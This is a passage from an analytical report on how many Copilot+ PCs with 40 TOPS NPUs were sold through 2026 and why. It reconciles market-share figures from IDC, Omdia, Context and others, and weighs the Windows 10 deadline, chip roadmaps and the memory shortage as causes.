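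If the critics are right, some people bought a Copilot+ PC for features that Microsoft could have allowed on other PCs, and their purchases would overstate the demand for NPUs. Microsoft had practical reasons to require an NPU, which uses little power and gave developers a common minimum to rely on. Both reasons are weaker for a desktop that is always plugged in and has a powerful graphics card. Microsoft's reported tests of Copilot+ features on such cards in June 2026 suggest that at least some of the features could run without an NPU.

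The Thurrott article also predicted that every PC would eventually be a Copilot+ PC, and compared the NPU to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that protects encryption keys. TPMs were optional until Windows 11 required them, so the number of PCs with one doesn't measure how much people wanted it. Yet many owners rely on a TPM every time they start a laptop with an encrypted drive. An NPU that buyers didn't ask for could become just as useful if Windows and other programs make enough use of it.

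### The view that Copilot+ raised the baseline

Engadget judged that Copilot+ had failed as a pitch to consumers, but credited Microsoft with improving the hardware and with "industry-wide cat herding that's rare to see in the PC space". Apple had moved its computers to its own efficient chips, with built-in neural processors, largely by its own decision. Microsoft had to wait for Qualcomm, Intel and AMD to make suitable chips and for many separate manufacturers to build laptops around them. The Copilot+ standard gave all these companies the same target.

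On this view, buyers benefited even if they never used an AI feature. The standard required at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which helps with ordinary tasks such as keeping many browser tabs open. The launch also pushed Microsoft to improve Windows on Arm, which gave people who wanted a thin laptop with long battery life another good option. Engadget's reviewer had never expected to love a Surface with a Snapdragon chip, but the newer models changed the reviewer's mind.

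The memory minimum was the easiest part to reverse. In 2026 Microsoft released Surface models with 8 gigabytes of memory, including a $1,299 business laptop, according to Windows Latest (2026). TechSpot attributed the change partly to memory shortages caused by demand for AI. These models weren't Copilot+ PCs. Endicott (2026), in *Why Microsoft's cheapest new Surfaces might accidentally be its best*, suggested that this might be an advantage, because they ran Windows without the background AI processes.

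The gains in chips and in Arm software are likely to last longer. A manufacturer can cut the memory in next month's laptops, but a chipmaker plans an NPU years ahead, and apps already adapted for Arm will stay that way. It is harder to say how much credit Microsoft deserves. Intel and AMD were already putting NPUs into laptop chips before May 2024 and would probably have made them faster anyway, so the Copilot+ standard may mainly have made 40 TOPS NPUs arrive sooner.

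### The four points in dispute

Microsoft and its critics disagree about how many Copilot+ PCs have been sold. Microsoft cites tens of millions of PCs a year, while critics cite the very low shares of the first year. Both could be right, because the figures cover different periods and buyers.

They also disagree about why people bought Copilot+ PCs. Sales figures alone can't show why, for the reason illustrated in the model above. Surveys can help, but the best evidence would come from the choices of buyers who could pick between two similar laptops, one with a 40 TOPS NPU and one without, at known prices.

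Why owners bought a PC with an NPU is a separate question from whether they use the NPU. A company that replaced its laptops only because Windows 10 support was ending may have staff who use the NPU in every video call, while a company that paid extra for an NPU may hardly use it.

The last dispute is over whether the category still means anything. Windows Latest argued that the distinction became harder to explain as ordinary laptops gained NPUs. Bowden (2026) reported in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* that by September 2026 Microsoft had stopped calling its new Surfaces Copilot+ PCs. *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows* (2026), another Thurrott article, describes an earlier label, "Always Connected PCs", which Microsoft and Qualcomm once used for Arm laptops with cellular modems and which later spread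 to some Intel machines. A label like this can lose its purpose because buyers ignore it, or because so many PCs qualify that it no longer distinguishes any of them.

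## How many Copilot+ PCs have been sold

Microsoft has not published a total for Copilot+ PCs sold, so any total has to be estimated from research firms' figures. Those figures show very slow sales in 2024 and a market share of a few percent for most of 2025. For 2026, they cover the size of the PC market but include little about Copilot+ PCs. Under the assumptions below, PC makers had shipped an estimated 35 million to 75 million Copilot+ PCs by the end of September 2026, which would be 2 to 4 percent of the Windows computers in use.

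### What the research firms count

IDC, Gartner and Omdia estimate shipments from PC makers to resellers and customers. Mercury Research counts processors, which PC makers buy before they build the laptops. Context records sales by European distributors to shops and IT resellers, and Circana tracks purchases. The same laptop can therefore appear in one firm's figures months before another's.

The firms also define an AI PC differently. Canalys, which later became part of Omdia, counted any desktop or notebook with "a chipset or block for dedicated AI workloads", including Macs. Circana also counted PCs with powerful graphics processors, according to Trend Hunter's *Circana is Monitoring AI PC Adoption Rates to Gauge AI Market*. A gaming laptop with no NPU could therefore count as an AI PC under Circana's definition but not under Canalys's.

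Canalys reported that 13.3 million AI-capable PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2024, or 20 percent of all PC shipments. Only 53 percent of them, about 7 million, ran Windows. DIGIT, reporting the same data, said these made up 12 percent of Windows PCs. Most of the 7 million would have had NPUs too slow for the Copilot+ standard, so the Copilot+ share of all PC shipments would have been many times smaller than 20 percent.

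### The slow start in 2024

Circana published its first figures on July 2, 2024, two weeks after Copilot+ PCs went on sale. Eight percent of the notebooks bought so far in 2024 were AI PCs, and "only two percent of these products" had an NPU of 40 TOPS or more. This could mean 2 percent of AI PCs (0.16 percent of notebooks) or 2 percent of all notebooks. The smaller figure is much more likely, because two weeks of sales could hardly have made up 2 percent of half a year's purchases.

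The best early evidence comes from sales of PCs with Qualcomm chips, since every Copilot+ PC had one until AMD's laptops arrived in summer 2024. Canalys estimated that PCs with Snapdragon X chips made up less than 1.5 percent of the Windows market in the third quarter of 2024. About 720,000 Snapdragon laptops had been sold since launch, according to TechRadar's *Only about 720000 Qualcomm Snapdragon laptops sold since launch*. Microsoft shipped the most, having moved most of its Surface range to the new chips.

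Snapdragon figures stopped being a good proxy for all Copilot+ PCs once Intel and AMD joined the category. Kuo reports in *Intel and AMD solidify AI PC positions* that by early 2026 Qualcomm had dropped from 100 percent of Copilot+ PCs to third place in Europe, behind Intel and AMD. A low share for Arm laptops in 2025 or 2026 therefore doesn't mean a low share for Copilot+ PCs.

Two broader estimates for 2024 are less useful. IDC expected 3 percent of the year's PCs to meet Microsoft's standard, according to *Microsoft Is Struggling to Get Companies Onboard the AI PC Hype Train*, an article about a Bloomberg report. IDC later put 2024 shipments at 263.3 million, so 3 percent would have been almost 8 million machines, nearly all in the second half of the year. Engadget reported that Mercury Research put Copilot+ PCs at less than 10 percent of systems shipped in the third quarter. This is only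 an upper limit, so the true share could have been 1 percent.

IDC's figures for early 2025 suggest that its forecast was too high. According to Engadget, they show that Copilot+ PCs made up 1.9 percent of all PCs and 2.3 percent of Windows PCs in the first quarter. IDC (2025) counted 63.2 million PCs in that quarter, so PC makers shipped about 1.2 million Copilot+ PCs. If they had shipped 8 million in the previous half-year, their quarterly volume would have had to fall by about 70 percent just as more models came out.

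### Growth in 2025

Most of the evidence for the rest of 2025 comes from Europe. In the second quarter, European distributors shipped 1.2 million AI-capable PCs, of which only 9 percent, or about 108,000, were Copilot+ PCs, according to Context data in TechRadar's *AI PCs are here*. Context's *AI PC Momentum Builds* (2025) reported 15 percent for July and August. Since AI-capable models were 39 to 40 percent of notebook sales, Copilot+ PCs had reached about 6 percent of all notebooks sold, up from roughly 2 percent at the beginning of the year. Context attributed the growth to new chip suppliers, a wider choice of models and price cuts. Its analyst Marie-Christine Pygott still called demand "restrained", but thought the market might be at a turning point.

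A weekly report from March 2025 shows a faster rise, which Context's chief analyst attributed to a spike in supply. AI notebooks' share of European distributors' sales briefly reached 50 percent after jumping 11 points in a single week, according to ChannelWeb's *AI PCs surge to 50 per cent share of notebook sales*. A "more advanced type" reached 6 percent of the total market, and sales of the advanced business models rose 90 percent in the same week. One large delivery can cause a rise like that, and the advanced models may include more than Copilot+ PCs, since Context describes them as laptops with high-performance chips for intensive tasks.

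The share was higher in British shops. TechTarget's *AI laptops gain momentum as retailers report summer sales surge* (2026) says AI-capable models made up 31 percent of UK notebook sales and Copilot+ PCs made up 30 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all notebooks sold.

| Period | Estimate from | Region and measure | What the firm counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Circana, in Trend Hunter | Purchases | Notebooks with a 40 TOPS NPU | Probably 0.16% of notebooks |
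| Q3 2024 | Canalys, in TechRadar | Worldwide shipments | Snapdragon X PCs | Under 1.5% of Windows PCs |
| Q3 2024 | Mercury Research, in Engadget | Shipments | Copilot+ PCs | Under 10% of PCs |
| Early 2025 | Context | European distributors' sales | Copilot+ PCs | About 2% of notebooks |
| Q1 2025 | IDC, in Engadget | Worldwide shipments | Copilot+ PCs | 1.9% of PCs |
| One week, March 2025 | Context, in ChannelWeb | European distributors' sales | "More advanced" AI laptops | 6% of notebooks |
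| Q2 2025 | Context, in TechRadar | European distributors' shipments | Copilot+ PCs | 9% of AI-capable PCs |
| July–August 2025 | Context | European distributors' sales | Copilot+ PCs | About 6% of notebooks |
| Summer 2025 | TechTarget | UK retail sales | Copilot+ PCs | About 9% of notebooks |

Figures for AI PCs in general are even higher, but they can't be used as Copilot+ sales figures. Canalys put AI PCs at 23 percent of PCs shipped in the last quarter of 2024, and Omdia put them at 42.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Gartner (2025) forecast 77.8 million AI PCs for 2025, or 31 percent of the market, and a 55 percent share for 2026. AI-capable PCs rose to about 44 percent of units sold by European distributors during 2025, according to Context figures in Computer Weekly's *Acer*.

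Growth rates are also a poor guide to sales, because the category started from almost nothing. Omdia predicted that shipments of Copilot+ laptops with Intel and AMD chips would grow by 17,000 percent in 2025, according to TweakTown's *Analyst predicts*. The number of laptops this represents depends on the starting figure, since a 171-fold increase would turn 10,000 laptops into 1.7 million and 100,000 into 17 million.

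In 2025 businesses were more likely than consumers to buy notebooks with NPUs, but they seem to have been less likely to buy ones with NPUs powerful enough for a Copilot+ PC. Context found that 46 percent of notebooks sold through commercial channels were AI-capable, compared with 29 percent of those sold through consumer channels. Copilot+ PCs were 30 percent of the AI-capable notebooks sold in British shops, but only 15 percent of those sold through European distribution, which also supplies businesses.

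India showed a similar pattern. Shenoy and Singh (2026) of IDC report that "basic" AI notebooks made up 86.6 percent of AI notebook shipments there in 2025, mainly because of enterprise purchases and consumer promotions. Apple had 70.9 percent of the more powerful "GenAI" class. If that share applies to the whole class, Windows machines with powerful NPUs were about 4 percent of India's AI notebooks. Davuluri's figure for business laptops in October 2026 would therefore reflect a sharp change in the laptops companies were getting.

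### How the percentages fit together

Nadella put Copilot+ PCs at 15 percent of premium laptops in the US, and IDC put them at 1.9 percent of PCs worldwide. The figures are for consecutive quarters, and the same sales can produce both because IDC's figure covers a much larger market.

Consumer PC shipments in the United States rose 6 percent to 8.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Omdia, so they were about 7.7 million a year earlier, the season Nadella was describing. Suppose that a third of those were premium laptops, and that Copilot+ PCs were 15 percent of that third. That gives about 385,000 Copilot+ PCs, which can be expressed as:

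- 15 percent of premium consumer laptops in the United States
- 5 percent of all consumer PCs in the United States
- 2.2 percent of all PCs in the United States, including those for businesses
- 0.6 percent of all PCs shipped worldwide

American businesses and buyers outside the United States would then need to add about 800,000 machines to reach the 1.2 million that IDC's share implies for the following quarter. The one-third share is only an example, but the two claims are compatible at any plausible value.

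As prices fell, a smaller share of Copilot+ PCs also counted as premium. In the fourth quarter of 2024, PCs priced between $1,000 and $2,000 brought in 55.7 percent of AI PC revenue, according to Futurum Group. *AI notebook prices drop as retailers face tough trade-offs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, notebooks with at least 40 TOPS sold for an average of €822 at retail in the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, a third less than a year earlier. If Microsoft had published its premium-laptop figure again for the 2025 holidays, the figure would have left out many of the Copilot+ PCs on sale.

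Davuluri's share uses another denominator. For example, if PC makers ship 245 million PCs in a year and 35 million are Copilot+ business laptops, those laptops could be 40 percent of business laptops but only 14 percent of all PCs.

### The size of the PC market in 2025 and 2026

Testing Davuluri's figures starts with the number of laptops shipped. According to Omdia, PC makers shipped 279.5 million PCs in 2025, of which 220.4 million were laptops. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) of IDC put total PC shipments at 284.7 million, while Gartner put them at just over 270 million.

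The PC market grew slightly at the start of 2026 and then shrank quickly. IDC counted 65.6 million PCs in the first quarter, up 2.5 percent, according to Thurrott's *IDC Reports 2.5 Percent PC Sales Growth in Q1*. TechInsights' *Commercial Refresh and Cost Pressures Shape Notebook PC Market in Q1 2026* (2026) put laptops at 51.4 million, with growth coming partly from businesses replacing old machines. Omdia (2026) counted 65.7 million PCs in the second quarter, down 3.6 percent. Its third-quarter total was 58.1 million, down 21.2 percent, including 46.4 million laptops, according to Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3*.

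Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, forecasts a 27 percent drop in the fourth quarter. Omdia's figure for the same quarter of 2025 was 75 million PCs, so that drop would leave about 55 million and bring the 2026 total to 244 million. This total mixes three firms' methods, but it is very close to Omdia's own forecast of 245 million. Laptops make up about 79 percent of Omdia's totals, so about 194 million should ship in 2026.

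These totals are uncertain. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million PCs, 4.6 million more than Omdia did. That gap is almost four times the number of Copilot+ PCs implied by IDC's share figure for early 2025.

### Whether "tens of millions" follows from 40 percent

Omdia's worldwide totals combine business and consumer laptops, so the business share has to come from regional data. In IDC's Asia/Pacific region, businesses and other organisations bought 56.6 million PCs in 2025 and consumers bought 50.1 million, according to Ong and Gornicki (2026), which puts the commercial share at 53 percent. In the United States, consumers accounted for 8.2 million of the 18.2 million PCs in Omdia's fourth-quarter total, according to MacTech's *Mac sales dip 5.3% year over year* (2026), which leaves 55 percent for all other buyers.

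Both percentages include desktops, so the share for laptops alone could differ somewhat. The table below uses 45 and 55 percent. It also includes 35 percent, in case Davuluri left out schools, governments, Macs and Chromebooks.

| Business share of all laptops | Business laptops, 2025 | 40% of them | Business laptops, 2026 | 40% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 77 million | 31 million | 68 million | 27 million |
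| 45% | 99 million | 40 million | 87 million | 35 million |
| 55% | 121 million | 48 million | 107 million | 43 million |

Every result is in the tens of millions. If Copilot+ PCs made up 40 percent of business laptops for a full year, there were at least 27 million of them, even with the narrow definition and the shrinking market of 2026.

This also settles much of the doubt about what "tens of millions" meant in Millward's report. The business laptop market is several times larger than the 20 million assumed in the lowest reading, which put Copilot+ PCs at about 8 million. The phrase matches the table if it meant Copilot+ business laptops, and consumer models raise the number further if it meant all Copilot+ PCs.

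The remaining weakness is that the 40 percent share may not apply to a full year. If half of Omdia's 46.4 million laptops in the third quarter of 2026 were business machines, that would be about 23 million, and 40 percent of those is 9.3 million. That rate would give 37 million a year, but PC makers wouldn't have built that many over the previous 12 months if the share had only just reached 40 percent. To build 20 million Copilot+ business laptops in 2026, they would need an average share of 19 to 29 percent, depending on the total number of business laptops. A share that climbed steadily from 10 to 40 percent would average 25 percent, which is enough to reach 20 million in two of the table's three cases.

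The 40 percent figure is harder to check, because the independent counts of Copilot+ PCs in the series above all date from 2025 or earlier. Context's figures for July and August 2025 imply that Copilot+ PCs made up about 7 percent of European business notebooks, if they were 15 percent of AI-capable models in commercial channels too. The share would have been lower if businesses were buying PCs with weaker NPUs than consumers were, as the British retail figures suggest. It would have had to grow about sixfold in little more than a year to reach 40 percent by October 2026.

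That is fast but possible. A laptop line can go from 0 to 100 percent Copilot+ when its maker changes the processor, and the chips that Intel, AMD and Qualcomm brought out for 2026 had much faster NPUs. Memory shortages could have helped some models too. Intel's Lunar Lake chips have memory in the same package, which partly protected PC makers from the shortage, Pygott told Kuo. Counterpoint Research had forecast that "AI-advanced" PCs, a wider category that includes Macs, would make up more than half of all shipments in 2026, which is consistent with Davuluri's figure. On balance, the 40 percent figure is plausible, and if it is right, "tens of millions" follows easily.

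### From machines built to machines in use

On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said PC makers and their sales partners "continued to build inventory" because memory prices were rising (Microsoft, 2026). By October, IDC reported that resellers were worried about having too much stock. So some of the Copilot+ PCs in the year's production figures were probably still in warehouses when Davuluri spoke.

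On the same call, Nadella said that more than 1.6 billion Windows devices were active each month. Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Analysis* (2026) called it the highest figure Microsoft had ever given for Windows use. Even if companies and consumers put 40 million Copilot+ PCs into use in a year, those machines would make up only 2.5 percent of active Windows devices.

Estimating the total since 2024 takes more guesswork. The low and high cases below count only laptops and use the market sizes given above. In both cases, Copilot+ PCs are assumed to have reached 40 percent of business production by October 2026, but earlier in the high case.

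| Period | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2024 | 2 million | 4 million | 0.7 to 1 million by September, then 1.2 to 3 million in the fourth quarter |
| 2025 | 10 million | 17 million | 1.2 million in the first quarter; then 3, 5 and 8 percent of laptops in the next three quarters (low) or 5, 8 and 15 percent (high) |
| January–September 2026 | 22 million | 53 million | 150 million laptops, half for business; average shares of 20 percent for business and 10 percent for consumers (low) or 40 and 30 percent (high) |
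| **Total** | **34 million** | **74 million** | |

The 2024 estimate starts from Canalys's figure for Snapdragon machines and adds some allowance for AMD and Intel models. The estimates for the second and third quarters of 2025 apply European shares to the whole world. They could be too high, since India's figures suggest a slower start there. The 8 and 15 percent used for the fourth quarter are guesses at how far the growth that Context saw in the summer had continued.

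Gartner's 2025 forecast of 77.8 million AI PCs offers a check on the estimate of 10 to 17 million Copilot+ PCs. Apple shipped 25.6 million PCs that year, according to Ubrani and Bouchard, which leaves about 52 million Windows AI PCs if Gartner counted Macs. Copilot+ PCs would then be 20 to 33 percent of them. That is above Context's 15 percent for the summer, as expected if the share kept rising, but reaching 17 million would have required very strong sales at the end of the year.

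In both cases, about two thirds of the total comes from the first nine months of 2026, the period with the least independent evidence. In the low case, PC makers built only about 17 million Copilot+ business laptops in the 12 months to September, so "tens of millions" would have to include consumer models.

If a tenth of all these machines were unsold or out of use, 31 to 67 million were active, or 1.9 to 4.2 percent of 1.6 billion Windows devices. A developer whose program needs a 40 TOPS NPU could therefore reach at most about one Windows user in 24. The share is higher among business laptops. If organisations buy about 90 million laptops a year and replace them every four years, they have 360 million in use. If half of the estimated Copilot+ PCs went to businesses, they would make up about 5 to 10 percent of those laptops, before any allowance for unsold stock.

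The overall share will rise slowly even if every new PC is a Copilot+ PC. PC makers other than Apple shipped about 259 million machines in 2025, including Chromebooks, and at that rate it would take more than six years to ship 1.6 billion.

Some survey results suggest much wider use. *Don't fall behind* (Mainelli, 2026) reports that 75 percent of American organisations in a Qualcomm-sponsored survey expected to have deployed their first Copilot+-class PCs by the end of 2026. This is believable, because a company can reach that milestone with one laptop. But the answers also imply that 29 percent of them had converted at least half of their PCs by the end of 2025.

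Sales were probably too low to support that. Omdia counted 71.5 million PCs shipped in the United States in 2025. If 55 percent went to organisations, and organisations keep a PC for four years, they have about 157 million in use. If half the PCs at 29 percent of organisations were Copilot+ PCs, and those organisations were of average size, they would have about 23 million Copilot+ PCs. That is more than the high estimate for all Copilot+ PCs shipped worldwide by then. Those organisations may have been unusually small, or some respondents may have counted any PC with an NPU.

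## Why organisations and consumers bought them

The end of Windows 10 support helps explain why so many organisations bought new PCs in 2025, but not why a larger share of those PCs met the Copilot+ standard, because Windows 11 doesn't need an NPU. The best-supported explanation for the rising share is that chipmakers put faster NPUs into the processors for ordinary business laptops. The memory shortage of 2026 probably raised the share further by affecting the cheapest PCs most. PC makers have given conflicting accounts of how much interest in AI contributed.

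### The end of Windows 10 support

Microsoft stopped providing free security updates for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Windows 10 PCs still work, but without updates they become steadily easier to attack, and few IT departments will accept that for long. Many older PCs couldn't upgrade to Windows 11 because they lacked a recent enough processor or TPM.

Six weeks after the deadline, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors that about 1.5 billion PCs were in use (Dell Technologies, 2025). By his rough estimate, 500 million of them could run Windows 11 but hadn't moved to it, and another 500 million couldn't run it. Clarke called both groups "rich opportunities", but only the second group needed new machines, since owners in the first could upgrade for free. Replacing every PC in the second group would take the whole industry about 21 months at its 2025 rate of output.

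Many owners were in no hurry to upgrade. Clarke said the move to Windows 11 was 10 to 12 percentage points behind the previous transition at the same stage. Dell expected PC sales to be roughly flat the following year, so it didn't foresee a rush to replace half a billion machines.

Extended updates made it easier to delay buying a new PC. Microsoft sold them to organisations for up to three years, at $61 per PC for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. Consumers could get one extra year for $30, or free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. A company could delay buying a $1,000 laptop by a year for about 6 percent of its price, but a three-year delay cost $427. In February 2025, IDC (2025) expected most firms to keep buying Windows 11 PCs through the year, and some to pay for updates or upgrade the machines they had. Japanese businesses moved early,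 and IDC expected double-digit growth in Japan.

A company that delayed replacing its PCs was also more likely to end up with Copilot+ PCs. In mid-2025, they made up only a few percent of sales, so a typical replacement had a slower NPU or none. A company that paid $61 for extended updates and bought the laptop in autumn 2026 had many more qualifying models to choose from. The updates may therefore have increased the number of Copilot+ PCs bought, even where nobody wanted the NPU.

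The timing is the main reason to doubt that the deadline itself drove Copilot+ PCs' share. They had a small share in 2025, when the deadline was closest, and a much larger one a year later. Alspach (2026) reports in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* that by November 2026 HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, considered the Windows 11 refresh "mostly behind us". HP still expected AI PCs to keep gaining share the following year, so it was counting on something other than the Windows 10 deadline.

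### What chipmakers put in business laptops

Every Snapdragon X chip met the Copilot+ standard from the start. AMD had a qualifying series for business laptops from October 2024, but in 2025 it also sold cheaper business chips that did not qualify, with NPUs of up to 16 TOPS.

Intel, the largest supplier of PC processors, split its 2025 range in a similar way. Its Core Ultra 200V chips qualified for Copilot+ PCs, but the 200U and 200H chips used in many ordinary business laptops had NPUs that reached only about 13 TOPS. An organisation could still have good reason to choose a chip with the slower NPU, because the 200V's memory is built into the processor package, is limited to 32 gigabytes and can't be expanded later.

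The faster chips that Intel and AMD released from January 2026 changed mid-range laptops. They arrived between summer 2025, when Copilot+ PCs made up a few percent of European notebook sales, and October 2026, when Davuluri put them at 40 percent of business laptop production. A share well below 100 percent makes sense partway through a changeover, since manufacturers keep building older models for a while.

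In 2026 buyers could still choose an older model, a cheaper one with a weaker chip, or one with too little memory to qualify. But large organisations usually approve a few standard laptops and buy them for a year or more, because identical machines are easier to support. When the manufacturer replaces an approved model, the IT department tends to take its successor. Avoiding the NPU would mean buying an older processor or testing a different product line, and a company that doesn't care about the NPU has little reason to do either.

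PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* gives an example of how little choice some buyers had. At a briefing for CES, the January trade show in Las Vegas, Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, said everything the company was announcing had an NPU. He didn't say how many reached 40 TOPS, so his statement shows how common NPUs had become but not how many of the machines were Copilot+ PCs.

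IDC's forecast of February 2025 depended partly on demand. It noted that AI PC purchases had "faced hurdles", but expected a stronger supply of software by late 2025 to help make most new PCs capable of generative AI by 2026. The software arrived more slowly than that, but the hardware spread anyway, as would be expected if supply drove adoption. Still, chipmakers presumably wouldn't have devoted chip area to bigger NPUs if they had expected nobody to use them.

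### Battery life and performance

Some early buyers chose a Copilot+ PC deliberately, but for its processor. In its 2024 launch post, Microsoft claimed that the machines outperformed Apple's MacBook Air and promised up to 22 hours of video playback or 15 hours of web browsing on one charge. Neither browsing nor ordinary video playback needs an NPU. For Windows users who had envied the battery life of Apple's laptops, the promised hours were a practical reason to buy a Snapdragon model.

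People who bought Snapdragon laptops for their battery life accepted the risk that some programs wouldn't run well on an Arm chip, so they weren't just taking whatever was in the shop, as critics suggest. But only about 720,000 of these laptops had been sold by autumn 2024. Even if battery life had been the reason for every sale, it would explain very little of a category that later reached tens of millions.

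Battery life could have had a larger effect through Intel. The company designed the Core Ultra 200V for thin laptops with long battery life, and it was also the Intel laptop family with a qualifying NPU in 2025. Someone who wanted long battery life without the compatibility risk of Arm would therefore often have bought a Copilot+ PC. Sales data would not distinguish this buyer from someone who wanted Recall.

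Battery life is a weaker explanation for the rise in 2026, because a Copilot+ PC no longer had to be a thin, low-power laptop once qualifying NPUs were common in mainstream chips.

### Interest in AI

Dell's public statements changed with the audience. In late 2024 its executives acknowledged that customers had been slower than expected to move to AI PCs. Michael Dell, the company's founder, told Fortune (2024) that this was not a concern because people usually underestimate PC refreshes. On the November 2025 investor call, chief financial officer David Kennedy said business customers had "prioritized rich configured AI-ready devices". Clarke said the PC market would "flourish", meaning roughly flat sales, and listed NPUs and small language models among the reasons.

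At the CES briefing a few weeks later, Clarke spoke of the "un-met promise of AI" and the expectation that AI would drive demand. Terwilliger said Dell had learned over the previous year, "especially from a consumer perspective", that people were "not buying based on AI". Terwilliger added that AI "probably confuses them more than it helps them understand a specific outcome". Dell had therefore stopped putting AI first when it presented its products, though it was still working on AI features.

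This is good evidence about consumers, since Dell had spent the previous year promoting AI PCs and had little to gain by admitting that the message hadn't worked. It is weaker evidence about businesses, because Dell was presenting XPS and Alienware machines, which it sells mostly to consumers and gamers. Kennedy was talking about commercial customers, so both statements can be true. But "AI-ready" laptops also tend to have newer processors and more memory, and Kennedy didn't say which of these the customers were paying for.

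heise online's *Dell*, whose reporter heard Terwilliger's remarks at an event for journalists, described Dell as the only major PC maker at the show to go against the AI theme. Howell's praise from around the same time was for how quickly Copilot+ PCs had spread, so it doesn't contradict Terwilliger's explanation of why people bought them.

TechSpot treated the question as settled in September 2026, but its main evidence about customers was Dell's admission, and it cited no sales or survey data.

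In November 2026, HP made the strongest case that customers wanted AI PCs. Its interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, said customers' senior executives "constantly" raised concerns about security, the cost of AI tokens and latency (the delay while a program waits for an answer from the cloud). They wanted to run more AI locally while keeping access to the cloud, and Broussard said the share of AI PCs in HP's shipments was "a result of that demand". That share was nearly 60 percent in the quarter to October, against a target of 50 percent.

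The concern about token costs is plausible. By 2026, agents had made cloud AI much more expensive for some businesses, which gave them a reason to want local AI. That reason hardly existed when Copilot+ PCs went on sale. But HP profits from selling more expensive machines, and the 60 percent may include AI PCs with NPUs below 40 TOPS. Parkhill also mentioned growth in workstations, many of which have powerful graphics processors. A company that wants to run large models locally may buy one of those and never use an NPU. Beating a sales target also does not show why customers bought, especially in a quarter when HP sold far fewer PCs overall.

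The surveys of organisations don't isolate the motive either. The Qualcomm-sponsored survey of American organisations asked about deployment, so an IT manager whose usual supplier had switched to qualifying chips could truthfully report having Copilot+-class PCs without wanting any AI feature. Omdia's figure for planned purchases is better evidence of motive, but it covers only organisations already running their own AI. A more informative survey would ask recent laptop buyers to list their reasons before mentioning AI, then ask how much extra they had been willing to pay for the NPU.

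### The memory shortage of 2026

A few companies make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in PCs, phones and servers. AI data centres need large amounts of it, including a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, which uses more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Memory makers earn more from these customers and have moved production towards them. New factories take years to build, so PC makers have had to compete for the remaining supply.

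According to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of available memory production capacity through long-term agreements and orders. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the average price of DRAM rose 47 percent, and the average price of NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, rose 63 percent.

Memory and storage made up 15 to 18 percent of the cost of an HP PC's parts at the beginning of the fiscal year and close to 40 percent by the last quarter, Parkhill said. If the other parts cost the same and the machines had the same amount of memory, memory and storage became three to nearly four times as expensive, and the total cost of parts rose by about 40 percent. Some of the increase may reflect a shift to machines with more memory.

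Higher DRAM prices make it harder for manufacturers to meet the Copilot+ standard, which requires 16 gigabytes of memory. If DRAM costs a manufacturer $4 a gigabyte, cutting a laptop from 16 to 8 gigabytes saves $32. At $14 a gigabyte it saves $112, which is a lot on a laptop that sells for $500. A laptop with 8 gigabytes doesn't qualify as a Copilot+ PC, however fast its NPU. IDC expected "a noticeable reduction in base RAM and SSD capacities" in PCs, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. Clarke had also warned in 2025 that specifications were likely to come down, mainly in the lower price bands, and Microsoft released Surface models with 8 gigabytes.

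The shortage also led PC makers to concentrate on expensive models, which can absorb higher memory prices, and to cut back the low end of the market. IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) says manufacturers were struggling to maintain full product ranges. If a manufacturer drops a cheap laptop that never qualified, the Copilot+ share of its production rises. For business laptops, this increase probably outweighed any decrease from 8-gigabyte versions, because most organisations wanted 16 gigabytes for ordinary office work anyway.

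HP's figures show how AI PCs' share of shipments can rise while the number shipped falls. HP's PC shipments dropped 29 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). For every 100 PCs HP shipped a year earlier, it now shipped 71, of which about 42 were AI PCs. If 30 of the original 100 were AI PCs, HP's AI PC shipments rose 40 percent, while its shipments of other PCs fell from 70 to 29. If 45 were AI PCs, its AI PC shipments fell, even though their share rose by almost 15 points.

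HP's PC revenue still grew by 14 percent in that quarter, so revenue per PC shipped was about 60 percent higher. In the previous quarter, units had already fallen 16 percent while revenue rose 18 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP Inc. Q3 2026* (2026). Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) found that manufacturers across the industry were raising prices faster than demand was dropping.

Fear of further price increases also became a reason to buy. Manufacturers and resellers stocked up in the first half of 2026, and IDC found that shipments then fell 9.1 percent from the second quarter to the third, when they normally rise. Some of the Copilot+ PCs built during the stocking-up were built because of memory prices, regardless of demand for the NPU.

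IDC repeatedly lowered its forecast for 2026 PC shipments as the shortage worsened. In November 2025 it expected a fall of 2.4 percent, and by March it expected a fall of 11.3 percent, according to *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (Ubrani and Reith, 2026). IDC also forecast that average PC prices would rise by 18.3 percent in 2026. Its latest forecast is that shipments will fall by 13.9 percent in 2026, to 255 million, and by another 11.2 percent in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest annual total since 2005. IDC expects growth of only 4 percent in 2028, when new memory factories should begin to help.

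A further fall in total sales would make the Copilot+ share an even less reliable measure of demand. If production of business laptops fell by 11.2 percent in 2027, in line with IDC's forecast for all PCs, a 40 percent share would rise to about 45 percent even if manufacturers built the same number of Copilot+ laptops as in 2026.

### What would separate the causes

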